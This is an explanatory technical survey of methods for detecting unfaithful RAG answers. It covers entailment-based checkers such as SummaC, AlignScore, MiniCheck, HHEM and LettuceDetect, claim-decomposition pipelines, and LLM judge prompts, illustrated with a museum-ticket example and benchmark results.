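With a threshold of 0.5, the checker passes A and flags B, C and D. It is right about the paraphrase in A and the swapped digits in B, both of which word overlap got wrong, and about the invented booking service in C. But D is a false alarm, because its support is split between two sentences and neither alone entails €24.

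The second step matters for longer answers. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a three-sentence summary whose best scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The worst-sentence rule scores the summary 0.04, while averaging gives 0.67, which is high enough to hide the unsupported sentence. Yet averaging worked better across the paper's six sets of summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1% against 68.8%. A likely reason is that a single mistake by the entailment model can decide the result under the worst-sentence rule. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, and these mistakes are independent, the rule flags about 40% of faithful ten-sentence answers.

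### From SummaC to AlignScore

Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models failed. One had an accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing. Laban and colleagues attribute the problem to the length of the texts, because the models had learned from pairs of sentences but were given a whole document and a whole summary. When Laban and colleagues tested a model this way on their own three-sentence example, it returned an entailment probability of 0.91, despite the unsupported sentence.

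Splitting both texts into sentences raised balanced accuracy from 56% to 70% for a model trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs. A model also trained on VitaminC scored 72% with or without splitting. VitaminC contains Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, with claims that one version supports and the other refutes. Better training data can apparently reduce the need to split the texts.

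Laban and colleagues also built a version called SummaC-Conv, which uses all the scores an answer sentence receives, because the highest may be a fluke. It sorts them into 50 bins and applies a learned weight to each bin. This raised balanced accuracy to 74.4%.

The next year, *TRUE* extended the comparison from summaries to dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking. Entailment models were among the best methods, as were systems that generate questions and compare the answers found in the two texts. Combining the two approaches worked better than using either alone, but every method had trouble with long inputs.

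AlignScore (2023) used a much wider range of training data, with 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection. It cuts the source into pieces of about 350 tokens, scores each answer sentence against every piece, and averages the highest score for each sentence. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) found in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* that many of the training examples were faulty. For instance, some model-generated answers labelled as wrong were right. They trained a new model on a cleaned set about a tenth as large, with added examples of altered names and numbers. Its average AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.83, compared with 0.80 for AlignScore.

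### MiniCheck, HHEM and LettuceDetect

Later checkers use training data made for the task. The table compares three of them. Their results come from different test sets, so the results cannot be used to rank the checkers.

| | MiniCheck-FT5 (2024) | HHEM-2.1-Open (2024) | LettuceDetect, large (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input length | Training documents averaged under 200 words; a later version takes 32,768 tokens | No fixed limit; the first HHEM took 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
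| Training data | 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an entailment dataset | Not given in Vectara's announcement | About 15,000 labelled answers from RAGTruth |
| Output | Support score for one sentence | Score from 0 to 1 for the whole answer | Probability of an error for each answer token |
| Reported result | Balanced accuracy of 74.7% on ten datasets | Balanced accuracy of 63% to 79% on interviews and council meetings | F1 of 79.2% on RAGTruth |

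*MiniCheck* (2024) addresses the problem with answer D by using training documents, written by GPT-4, in which no single sentence supports the claim. Each claim is first split into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. It then writes a document that includes all of these sentences. Leaving out one of them gives a second document that no longer supports the claim.

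For the claim "Mia gets in free", the two sentences might be "Mia is four" and "Children under 6 enter free". The training data labels the claim as supported when the document contains both sentences and as unsupported when it contains only one. The two documents are otherwise very similar, so the model can't tell them apart just by matching topics or words. Another procedure starts from real documents, removes one sentence at a time and has a language model judge whether the rest still supports a summary.

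Without the synthetic data, balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. The full model came close to GPT-4's 75.3%, and checking the 13,000 test items cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. These gains came despite noisy labels. When three of the researchers labelled 80 training examples by hand, they found that about a fifth of the automatic labels were wrong. Many of the disputed cases depended on how much a reader may infer. In one, the claim was that a couple had married in a certain town, but the document mentioned only that they lived there afterwards.

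The later version in the table, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, has 7.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), ten times as many as MiniCheck-FT5. It was still used for comparison in 2026.

**HHEM**, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, comes from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. To show how the model has improved, Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a summary that names the director and writers of the film *Boyhood*, although the source describes only the plot. The first version scored this summary 0.98, almost fully consistent, and version 2.1 scored it 0.26. The free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has about 110 million parameters, according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, and can run on an ordinary desktop computer.

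Vectara's paid version, HHEM-2.3, covers 11 languages and is considerably better than the open version in the company's own tests. It caught at least 76% of the unfaithful summaries in RAGTruth's news set, whatever the length of the article, while the open version never caught more than 38%. Vectara uses the paid checker for a public ranking of language models, which summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. HHEM-2.3 still appears to have been the ranking's checker in May 2026, judging from *hallucination leaderboard*, DEV.co's guide to the ranking. A company that relies on this ranking but runs the open model is using a much weaker checker than the ranking does.

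**LettuceDetect** (Kovács and Recski, 2025) shows which words in an answer are wrong. It joins the source, question and answer into one input and trains a model to label each answer token as supported or not. Neighbouring tokens with an error probability above 0.5 form a highlighted span. One RAGTruth answer about quartiles has "highest 75%" where the source has "lowest 75%", and the human annotators marked just those two words. RAGTruth's inputs are at most 2,632 tokens long, so the model can read each one whole.

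The F1 of 79.2% is for deciding whether an answer contains any error. By task, F1 ranges from 60% on news summaries to 89% on descriptions of data. F1 for locating the errors, measured by overlapping characters, is only 58.9%. Part of the gap may come from disagreement about where an error begins and ends. If the annotators mark "2 million" and the checker marks "Its population is 2 million.", the checker has found the error, but its character-level F1 is 49%.

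Others have since adapted the method. Verdha (2025), in *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG applications*, found that labelling tokens worked better than labelling sentences, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) added Danish and Icelandic. LettuceDetect's 2026 version, *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, is a small generative model that quotes each unsupported span instead of labelling tokens, and classifies the span as a contradiction, a fabricated reference or an unsupported addition. Its F1 on RAGTruth is 81.8%, second on its developers' list to the 83.9% of a fine-tuned model four times its size.

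The new version also covers the work of coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit software. Older checkers do poorly on this work. In *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), MiniCheck's 7B version flagged every coding answer, and HHEM-2.1-Open did no better than chance. The model card suggests this is because newly written code does not appear in the source, even when it is correct.

### Evidence in several places

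Answer D is a simple example of a common problem, and *MiniCheck* gives a harder one from an interview about airlines. A summary reports that some airlines consider bad weather and labour disputes to be beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepts the airlines' excuse about weather but rejects the one about labour. To spot the error, a checker has to combine the airlines' argument with the expert's later reply and test each half of the claim separately.

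Larger pieces of source text help if they happen to contain all the evidence. Splitting the museum notice into two-sentence blocks puts both of D's premises in the second block. But adding a sentence at the top would make the split fall between the two prices, and D would fail again. Overlapping blocks would solve this for neighbouring sentences, but not for evidence that is pages apart.

Cutting a long source into many pieces also creates more chances for a false match, because the checker keeps only the highest score. If each irrelevant piece has a 1% chance of wrongly appearing to support an invented statement, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% with 10 pieces and 63% with 100.

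A checker can instead read the whole source at once, but its accuracy can then fall as the source gets longer. In Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of 71.6% on summaries of shorter interviews and 62.6% on longer ones, while HHEM-2.3 stayed at about 78%. On city council meetings, however, both versions did better with the longer transcripts, so length is not the only influence.

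### Arithmetic and number formats

Even with both prices in one passage, a checker has to calculate that two adults at €12 and a free child come to €24. Entailment models can fail at much simpler tasks with numbers. Wang and colleagues gave AlignScore a source that lists the height of a mountain range as about "2,000 ft". A claim with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. The model also missed an error, giving 0.97 to a claim that misspelled the name of Napoleon's wife, Marie Louise, as "Mari Louze".

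They addressed this by training on rewritten numbers. For example, they changed "100" to "one hundred" in a supported claim and to "101" in an unsupported one. The score for "2000 ft" rose to 0.86. This training teaches a model to recognise the same number in another form, but D requires the model to calculate a new number.

### When neutral counts as an error

Most checkers merge "neutral" and "contradicted" into a single "unsupported" label. This is reasonable for measuring faithfulness, since C is as unfaithful as B, and it reduces accuracy little, if at all. SummaC-Conv's best version did no better with the contradiction scores added. But the user can't see from the merged label that the price in B needs correcting, while the booking service in C needs a source or should be removed.

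Merging the labels also penalises sentences that make no factual claim. If an answer ends with "Enjoy your visit!", the notice neither entails nor contradicts that sentence, so the worst-sentence rule can flag the whole answer. *TRUE* excludes opinions and small talk from its definition of factual content, but found that they caused trouble for all the methods it tested.

Some training sets also label neutral examples as contradictions. Wang and colleagues combined datasets with different labels, and when a dataset had only "aligned" and "not aligned", they usually changed "not aligned" to "contradiction". A model trained on such data may therefore give a high contradiction score when the source only lacks the information, so it could report C as conflicting with the notice.

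### Thresholds that fail on new data

A score of 0.5 can mean different things on different texts. HHEM-2.1-Open gave unfaithful summaries of RAGTruth's news articles a median score of at least 0.64, so most of them passed Vectara's threshold of 0.5. Unfaithful summaries of the longer council meetings had a median score of 0.08, and two-thirds of them fell below the threshold.

Researchers often avoid this problem by choosing a new threshold for each test set, using labelled examples from it. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, SummaC-Conv's balanced accuracy over ten datasets was 71.3% with separate thresholds and 62.1% with a single fixed one. On one set of very short news summaries, it fell from 69.7% to 54.5%, close to guessing. MiniCheck-FT5 lost only 0.4 points on average. A published score with tuned thresholds is therefore weak evidence of how well a checker will do on documents without labelled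 answers.

### A test on a bank's documents

In *RAGulator*, Poey, Liu and Zhong (2025), who work at the bank OCBC, tested checkers on the kind of material a business would use. They had people label 570 RAG responses, 386 about sustainability documents and 184 about credit policy. The labellers judged over 40% of the responses in each group to be "out-of-context", the paper's term for unfaithful.

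They also trained their own checkers on public data. Most of the unsupported examples were summary sentences paired with unrelated articles, and others were contradictions from an entailment dataset. They left out that dataset's neutral pairs, so the training data contained few plausible additions like the one in C. Their entailment-style model, based on the DeBERTa network, reads the source in pieces of up to 512 tokens and accepts a sentence if any piece supports it. Another checker, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), uses word overlap, embedding similarity and related measures.

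The table gives AUROC. The first column covers all the test data, of which 94% came from public datasets.

| Checker | All test data | Sustainability | Credit policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.923 | 0.825 | 0.809 |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.842 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 0.958 | 0.869 | 0.898 |
| The bank's DeBERTa model | 0.982 | 0.870 | 0.901 |
| The bank's random forest | 0.945 | 0.897 | 0.896 |

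Every checker did worse on the bank's documents than on the public data. The bank's DeBERTa model had the highest score on the public data, which resembled its training data, but the random forest did best on the sustainability responses. Similarity measures can therefore be competitive when a model learns how to combine them. The ranking on credit policy is much less certain, because an AUROC of 0.90 on 184 responses has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way.

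Splitting up the sources seems to have done little harm. On sources of up to 5,000 tokens, the bank's DeBERTa model performed about as well as MiniCheck's 7B version, which can read far longer inputs than DeBERTa can. The DeBERTa model was also twice as fast, checking 19 sentences a second. The bank now runs it while the language model is still writing, and shows the user each sentence only after it passes the check.

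## Splitting an answer into claims and finding the evidence

A checker that works sentence by sentence gives one verdict on "Adult tickets cost €12 and can be booked online", even though the notice supports only half of it. Such partly supported sentences are common. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check ChatGPT's short biographies against Wikipedia. The sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

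Many checkers therefore split the answer into claims. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Extract the claims.
2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Drop whatever no source could confirm or refute, such as greetings and opinions.
4. Find the parts of the source that bear on each claim.
5. Decide whether they support it, using an entailment model or an LLM judge.
6. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole answer.

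Few systems include all six. FActScore, an early and influential one, compares biographies with Wikipedia. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to RAG answers, using one prompt to extract statements and another to check them. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) reduces each claim to a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (adult ticket, costs, €12). Claimify, from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), prepares claims for other tools to check.

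| Step | FActScore | Ragas | RefChecker | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a claim | Short sentence with one fact | Short statement | Triplet | Full sentence, with added context in brackets |
| Making it stand alone | No separate step | No separate step, but the prompt includes the question | No separate step | Resolves ambiguous wording or drops the sentence |
| Uncheckable or irrelevant material | Human version counts irrelevant facts as unsupported | No filter | No filter | Drops uncheckable material |
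| Evidence | Passages found in Wikipedia | Everything the RAG system retrieved | The source, in pieces if the checker needs short inputs | – |
| Verdict | Supported or not | Supported or not | Supported, contradicted or neither | – |
| Result | Share of claims supported | Share of claims supported | Share of each verdict, or a strict rule | – |

### Which claims get extracted

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This splits into one claim about each state, but an extractor could go on to produce "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They ran four extraction methods on a set of answers from Microsoft Copilot and got between 7,420 and 27,717 claims, depending on the method. People and models also split sentences differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and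 human annotators extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT usually extracted more.

Most extracted claims follow from the answer, including about 99% of those from Claimify and VeriScore. But VeriScore produced the fewest claims of any method, and they covered only 56% of the checkable information, compared with 88% for Claimify. An error in the 44% that VeriScore missed would never reach the checker. DnD produced the most claims and covered 92%, but only 89% of its claims followed from the answer, and it turned about 80% of the uncheckable material into claims.

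Unusually, Claimify drops an ambiguous sentence if the surrounding text doesn't settle its meaning, even if parts of the sentence are clear. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence crediting AI with progress in clean energy and greener farming "at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies benefited in both fields or that each benefited in one. Dropping the sentence avoids checking a claim the answer may not have made, but any false statement in it also goes unchecked. A checker built on Claimify should therefore report dropped sentences as unchecked, since a user would otherwise assume they had passed.

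### Combining the verdicts

Suppose an answer reads "The museum opened in 1987, closes on Mondays, charges adults €21 and admits children under 6 free". The source notice supports three of its four claims, so the answer scores 75%. Another extractor might add "The museum has opened", "The museum closes at least one day a week", "The museum charges adults" and "The museum admits children". The notice supports all four additions, so the same answer would score seven out of eight, or 87.5%.

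The answer and its error are the same in both cases. With *k* unsupported claims out of *n*, the score is 1 − *k*/*n*, so every trivial claim the extractor adds brings the score closer to 100%. A system that flags answers below 80% would catch the wrong price with the first extractor and miss it with the second. So scores are comparable only if they come from the same extractor, a problem that *DecMetrics* (2025) also raises.

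Scoring an answer by its share of supported claims also gives every claim equal weight, so a medical answer with 19 correct statements and one wrong dose scores 95%.

How irrelevant claims are counted can matter just as much. Min and colleagues counted them as unsupported and gave the search-based system Perplexity a score of 71.5%. Perplexity had copied many of these claims from web pages that had little to do with the person. Leaving out the irrelevant claims would raise the score to about 85%.

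**A strict rule avoids the problem of padding.** It flags the answer if any claim lacks support, so adding trivial claims doesn't hide the wrong price. But, as with the worst-sentence rule for entailment models, each added claim is another chance for a false alarm. With an independent 5% chance for each supported claim, the checker flags a fully faithful answer of 20 claims with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

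The biographies that Min and colleagues studied averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the model. If a checker wrongly flagged 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one claim in 74% to 88% of fully supported biographies of those lengths. To keep that rate at 5% for answers with 20 claims, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of supported claims. In practice mistakes probably cluster, for example when one badly formatted table causes several, and the rate for whole answers would then be lower than this calculation suggests.

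These false alarms can also make a checker look better than it is. If it fails to flag the wrong price but flags the opening year by mistake, it still gets credit for flagging an unfaithful answer.

Some tools count only contradictions as errors. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used one of them, DeepEval, to score answers from several RAG systems. The systems' average faithfulness scores were 0.89 to 0.90, but answers written without any source scored 0.978 because they had nothing to contradict. Under this rule, the invented booking service in answer C would pass.

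### Searching the source for each claim

Ragas puts everything the RAG system retrieved into its checking prompt, so it has no search step. Small entailment models often can't take in that much text, so a checker that uses one has to select evidence for each claim.

*ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the company Deepchecks. It cuts the answer into pieces of at most 60 tokens, and a small classifier removes titles, greetings and other non-factual text. The system treats each remaining piece as a claim and retrieves the most relevant parts of the source, as many as fit into 512 tokens together with the claim. An entailment model scores the claim against these parts, and the final score gives extra weight to claims that fail.

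With publicly available models, this method had an F1 of 72% on RAGTruth. Deepchecks' own version, which uses a private entailment model and better retrieval, reached 83%. Ragas had an F1 of 52% and caught only 45% of the unfaithful answers. In its developers' own test, Ragas agreed with people 95% of the time, but it only had to pick the more faithful of two answers, one of which ChatGPT had written without the source.

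The 83% F1 overstates how well the system compares with other checkers. It comes from plain averages of precision and recall over RAGTruth's three tasks, whereas the published figures for the other systems pool all the answers. Pooling gives more weight to data descriptions, which account for about 60% of the unfaithful answers and are the system's weakest task, with a precision of 64%. With pooling, its F1 would be about 78%, slightly below LettuceDetect's 79%. That is still good for a system that, unlike LettuceDetect, was not trained on RAGTruth.

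### Checking locally, then against the whole source

A search can miss evidence, so *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks every claim twice. A language model first compares the claim with each of several overlapping pieces of the source. It then judges the claim again against the whole source, using the earlier result only as a hint about where to look.

Their example is a policy for a free trial. The source contains four sentences, in this order:

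- Only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension.
- Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity.
- The trial lasts 14 days.
- Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

The table shows the verdicts on an answer with five claims, using pieces of two sentences each.

| Claim | After the local check | After reading the whole source |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted |
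| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | No evidence | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | No evidence | No evidence |

The local check counts a claim as contradicted if any piece of the source contradicts it, and as supported if at least one piece supports it and none contradicts it. It finds no support for the fourth claim because no single piece contains both the eligibility rule and the length of the extension. Reading the whole source corrects this error. The final rule flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or unsupported.

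The main test used Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++, in which annotators relabelled 408 answers and summaries from RAGTruth and raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, finding one of the missing errors would have counted as a false alarm and lowered a checker's precision, while overlooking it would have left the checker's recall too high. LettuceDetect caught only 23% of the unfaithful answers on the new labels, compared with 75% for question answering and 56% for summaries on the original labels.

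RT4CHART had a precision of 84.5%, a recall of 71.8% and an F1 of 77.6% on RAGTruth++. The best competing system, Vectara's commercial checker, had an F1 of 42.4%. Its precision was 100% and its recall 27%, so a threshold that flagged more text than Vectara's recommended 0.5 would probably have narrowed the gap.

Most of RT4CHART's improvement over Vectara's checker is possible without splitting the answer. Yu and colleagues gave the same language model, GPT-4o mini, the whole source and answer in a single prompt and got an F1 of 72.7%, which accounts for about 86% of the improvement. Splitting the answer and checking it locally raised F1 only to 74.0%. The second reading added the remaining 3.6 points, mainly by raising recall from 65.5% to 71.8%.

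On a larger set of 2,675 answers, overall F1 was 84.5% with or without the second reading. Yu and colleagues made this set by having a language model look for mistakes in RAGTruth's labels and then reviewing the disputed cases themselves. Errors in the answers that both the original annotators and the model missed would have stayed unlabelled, which may favour checkers based on similar models.

The choice of model mattered more than the second reading. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger open model, raised F1 on RAGTruth++ to 88.7% but lowered it to 79.5% on the larger set, where precision fell to 66%. With GPT-4o mini, the full procedure cost about one cent per answer.

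### Errors that splitting introduces

**Lost qualifiers** are the most obvious problem. Hu and colleagues give the triplet (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. If an answer gives the wrong year for his presidency, the triplet leaves out the error. To avoid such losses, *TriQua* (2026) attaches qualifiers to each triplet and keeps words such as "not" inside the relation. In RT4CHART, the model is instructed to preserve negations, quantities, dates and expressions of certainty. The system still sometimes misses a change from "may" to "is", so keeping the hedge in the claim doesn't ensure that it affects the judge's verdict.

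A claim can also lose its context when it is extracted. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine an answer reporting that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim, "John Smith supports government regulations", seems complete. But a search might return evidence that he opposes regulating healthcare, and the checker would then reject a correct statement.

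To measure how often this matters, they added as much context as possible to each claim, searched the web for both the original and the expanded version, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine. The problem should be smaller for a checker with one short source, because it can retrieve fewer unrelated passages.

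**Pronouns and names** can lead to the wrong evidence. If a source describes two museums and the answer says "It closes on Mondays", the extractor must work out which museum "it" means. If it chooses wrongly, the checker will judge a claim that isn't in the answer. Leaving the pronoun in place is also risky, because a sentence about either museum could then seem to support the claim. A shared surname can cause the same problem. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence calls Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", and the extractor reduces this to "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a building architect named Miller would support that claim.

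Such mistakes seem fairly rare with recent models. In a manual check of 410 extracted claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one factual error and 13 claims that made no sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary answers, had problems in 11 of 120 passages, including five slight changes of meaning and two unresolved references. Correcting them by hand barely changed the scores. But such errors can matter more under a strict rule than in an average, because one badly worded claim can decide the verdict on the whole answer.

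**Relations between claims** can be lost when an answer is split. Suppose a source reports that a museum's director resigned in January and that the museum raised its prices in March. An answer reads "The museum raised its prices. Its director then resigned." The word "then" gives the wrong order, but it isn't part of either claim, so both claims pass. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) built a test set of such texts by having a language model rewrite summaries of books and television series so that each claim stayed correct but the overall story was false.

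An extractor could turn the relation between two claims into a separate claim, such as "The director resigned after the price rise". That works when the answer states the order explicitly, but readers also infer order and cause from the sequence of sentences. An answer with 20 claims has 190 pairs, and checking every pair for implied relations would take far more work than reading the answer once.

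**Missed evidence** can lead the checker to reject a correct claim, as happened with answer D, or accept a wrong one. For example, a source may state that the museum closes on Mondays and add, pages later, that it opens daily in August. If the search finds only the first rule, the claim "It closes on Mondays in August" will appear supported. Gerner and colleagues acknowledge that their 512-token limit allows only a few passages per claim and makes such misses more likely. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes scoring the retrieved passages again against the full original claim, which restores some of the context that splitting removed. Rescoring can improve the choice among retrieved passages, but it can't recover one that the search missed.

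Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its checker tended to accept a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of those parts.

### When a single reading does better

Splitting a claim into separate facts often does little to improve a strong language model's accuracy. *MiniCheck* tested this on claims of two to four facts each. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed and specialised checkers had mixed results, while checking cost two to four times as much. The paper advises against splitting unless it clearly improves accuracy.

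Splitting a claim can even make the verdict worse. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found this when it tested reasoning models on claims involving numbers, with each claim broken into yes/no questions. Some of the questions concerned side issues and distracted the models from the main point. The questions also added little, because the models already covered different aspects of a claim when they made several attempts at it. But *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting claims greatly improved the results of entailment models on numerical comparisons. This may be because entailment models can't break up a problem themselves, as reasoning models can.

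The form of the claims also affects the results. Hu and colleagues measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, and averaged it over seven checkers. Checking sentences scored 5 points higher than checking whole answers, and checking triplets scored 10 points higher than whole answers. But shorter free-form claims scored 3.5 points lower than sentences, partly because they overlapped. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict, and that otherwise it can make no difference or make results worse.

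A single reading is therefore the better choice when the source is short enough for a strong model to read whole and the user needs only a verdict on the answer. It may also catch a false order of events that the answer only implies. Splitting the answer is more useful when someone has to correct it. In Yu and colleagues' test, the single prompt was almost as good as the full RT4CHART procedure at deciding whether an answer contained an error, but much worse at locating errors, with an F1 of 8% compared with 40%.

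## How a language model judges support

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives a source, an answer and written instructions, and replies with a verdict. The single prompt that did nearly as well as RT4CHART's full procedure was an LLM judge. A judge needs no training for the task, and anyone can change its standard of support by rewriting the instructions, but its error rates can also change a great deal with the wording.

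### The parts of a judge prompt

FACTS Grounding is a Google test of how well models keep to a document when they answer a request. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tried seven judge prompts for it. The one that worked best for two of their three judges has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | The whole document |
| Question | The user's request |
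| Answer | The whole answer, which the judge must split into sentences |
| Definition of support | The source must entail the sentence, and the passages quoted as evidence must entail it fully |
| Outside knowledge | Not allowed unless it is truly trivial |
| Reasoning | A short rationale for each sentence |
| Output format | One record per sentence, with the sentence, a label, the rationale and an excerpt from the source |
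| Example | A four-sentence answer about apples and bananas, with the correct labels |

The prompt includes the question because a bare reply such as "€12" makes no sense without it. The rule against outside knowledge is there because the judge could otherwise rely on facts from its training. For example, it might pass answer C if it had learned that the museum sells tickets online. The fixed output format lets a program read the labels and flag the answer if any sentence fails.

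A judge that follows these instructions correctly should label the four museum answers like this:

| | Answer | Label | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Grown-ups pay twelve euros" | Supported | "Adult tickets cost €12." |
| B | "Adult tickets cost €21" | Contradictory | "Adult tickets cost €12." |
| C | "Adult tickets cost €12 and can be booked online" | Unsupported | None |
| D | "Two adults and a four-year-old pay €24" | Supported | "Adult tickets cost €12. Children under 6 enter free." |

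Word overlap ranked these answers backwards, and the entailment model that compared one source sentence at a time rejected D. A judge can get D right because it reads the whole notice, can do the sum, and can cite several excerpts together as evidence. Some trained checkers also read the whole source, but they return only a score, so the user can't see which sentences support it. A program can also search the source for each of the judge's excerpts to detect any that were made up.

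The prompt has a fourth label for sentences that need no support, so "Enjoy your visit!" doesn't count against an answer. It handles C less well, because the whole sentence gets one label and only the rationale can show that the first half is supported. The prompt also requires "straightforward, indisputable" evidence, and a judge that applies this literally might reject D because the museum could have a family ticket.

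### How much the wording matters

Jacovi and colleagues compared their prompts on about 400 answers that people had labelled. The table shows the results for four of the prompts, with recall first in each cell and the false positive rate second.

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole answer | 27% / 7% | 5% / 4% | 6% / 1% |
| Sentence by sentence, strict (the prompt above) | 66% / 35% | 44% / 5% | 68% / 17% |
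| Sentence by sentence, no demand for strictness | 53% / 31% | 31% / 4% | 47% / 12% |
| Sentence by sentence, with a double-check | 74% / 49% | 63% / 21% | 82% / 39% |

GPT-4o caught 6% of the unfaithful answers when the prompt asked for one verdict on the whole answer, and 82% when the prompt required an excerpt from the source for every sentence. The second prompt probably works better because the model has to check each sentence to find an excerpt, whereas it can give an overall verdict without checking them all. A lack of reasoning doesn't explain the low result, since the whole-answer prompt tells the model to think step by step.

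Demanding strictness raised both recall and false alarms for all three judges. Such wording works somewhat like the threshold on a similarity score, except that nobody can predict how far a given phrase will move the result. The best prompt also depends on the model. Claude did best with a different template, which caught 55% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of the faithful ones. All the recall figures have a margin of error of up to 12 points either way, because the reported rates imply only 62 unfaithful answers.

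Newer models are still sensitive to the prompt's wording. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested GPT-5 on 320 labelled answers with the older prompt and a slightly modified one. Their figures imply that the change raised GPT-5's recall from 28% to 68% and its false positive rate from 7% to 27%.

### Grades, labels and the place of the reasoning

A judge that replies only "yes" or "no", like the one in Sinha's study, gives the user no threshold to adjust. Three common ways to get a graded score are to ask the judge for a number, to read the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", and to run the judge several times and average the verdicts. Cheng and colleagues average three verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each answer in another part of their test suite, where the judge compares short answers with known correct ones. They also let the judge answer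 "unknown" when it is unsure whether the two match, and found that this made its other verdicts more accurate.

The order of verdict and reasoning could matter because a language model writes from left to right. Reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes first. In the FACTS format the label comes before the rationale, so the rationale can only justify a choice the model has already made. (Reasoning models are an exception, since they work through the problem before they write the output.)

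There is little evidence that this order makes a difference. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared the FACTS prompt with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, on four sets of human-labelled summaries. GPT-4o's average balanced accuracy was 76.6% with the FACTS prompt and 77.4% with the step-by-step prompt. The prompts differ in more than the order, so even this small gap may have another cause. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, set to high effort, did slightly worse than GPT-4o with both prompts.

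### FaithJudge: showing the judge labelled answers to the same source

The example in the FACTS prompt is about fruit, whatever the document is about. FaithJudge, proposed by Tamber and colleagues, uses much more specific examples. When the model judges a new summary of an article, its prompt contains other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. The annotations include the faulty words, the relevant part of the source and a label for how serious the error is.

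They tested this on FaithBench, which has 75 articles with ten summaries each, every one by a different language model. For each summary, the judge received the other nine with their annotations, and Tamber and colleagues compared its verdict with the human label. The main test leaves out summaries whose worst error was "benign" (absent from the article but supported by general knowledge) or "questionable". These are the balanced accuracies:

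| Judge | FACTS prompt alone | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Five of the six models improved by 11 to 19 points. Trained checkers did far worse when they scored whole summaries. AlignScore got 50.3%, HHEM-2.1-Open got 52.6% and MiniCheck's 7B version got 55.7%. HHEM reached 66.7% when it checked separate claims.

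These comparisons somewhat overstate FaithJudge's advantage. FaithBench uses articles on which existing checkers disagreed. Those checkers included HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, so the set is unusually hard for those two. The labelled examples helped o3-mini less on RAGTruth, which was not selected this way. Its balanced accuracy there rose from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries, from 81.6% to 85.4% on question answering, and from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of data. RAGTruth also offers fewer examples, since it has answers from only six models for each source.

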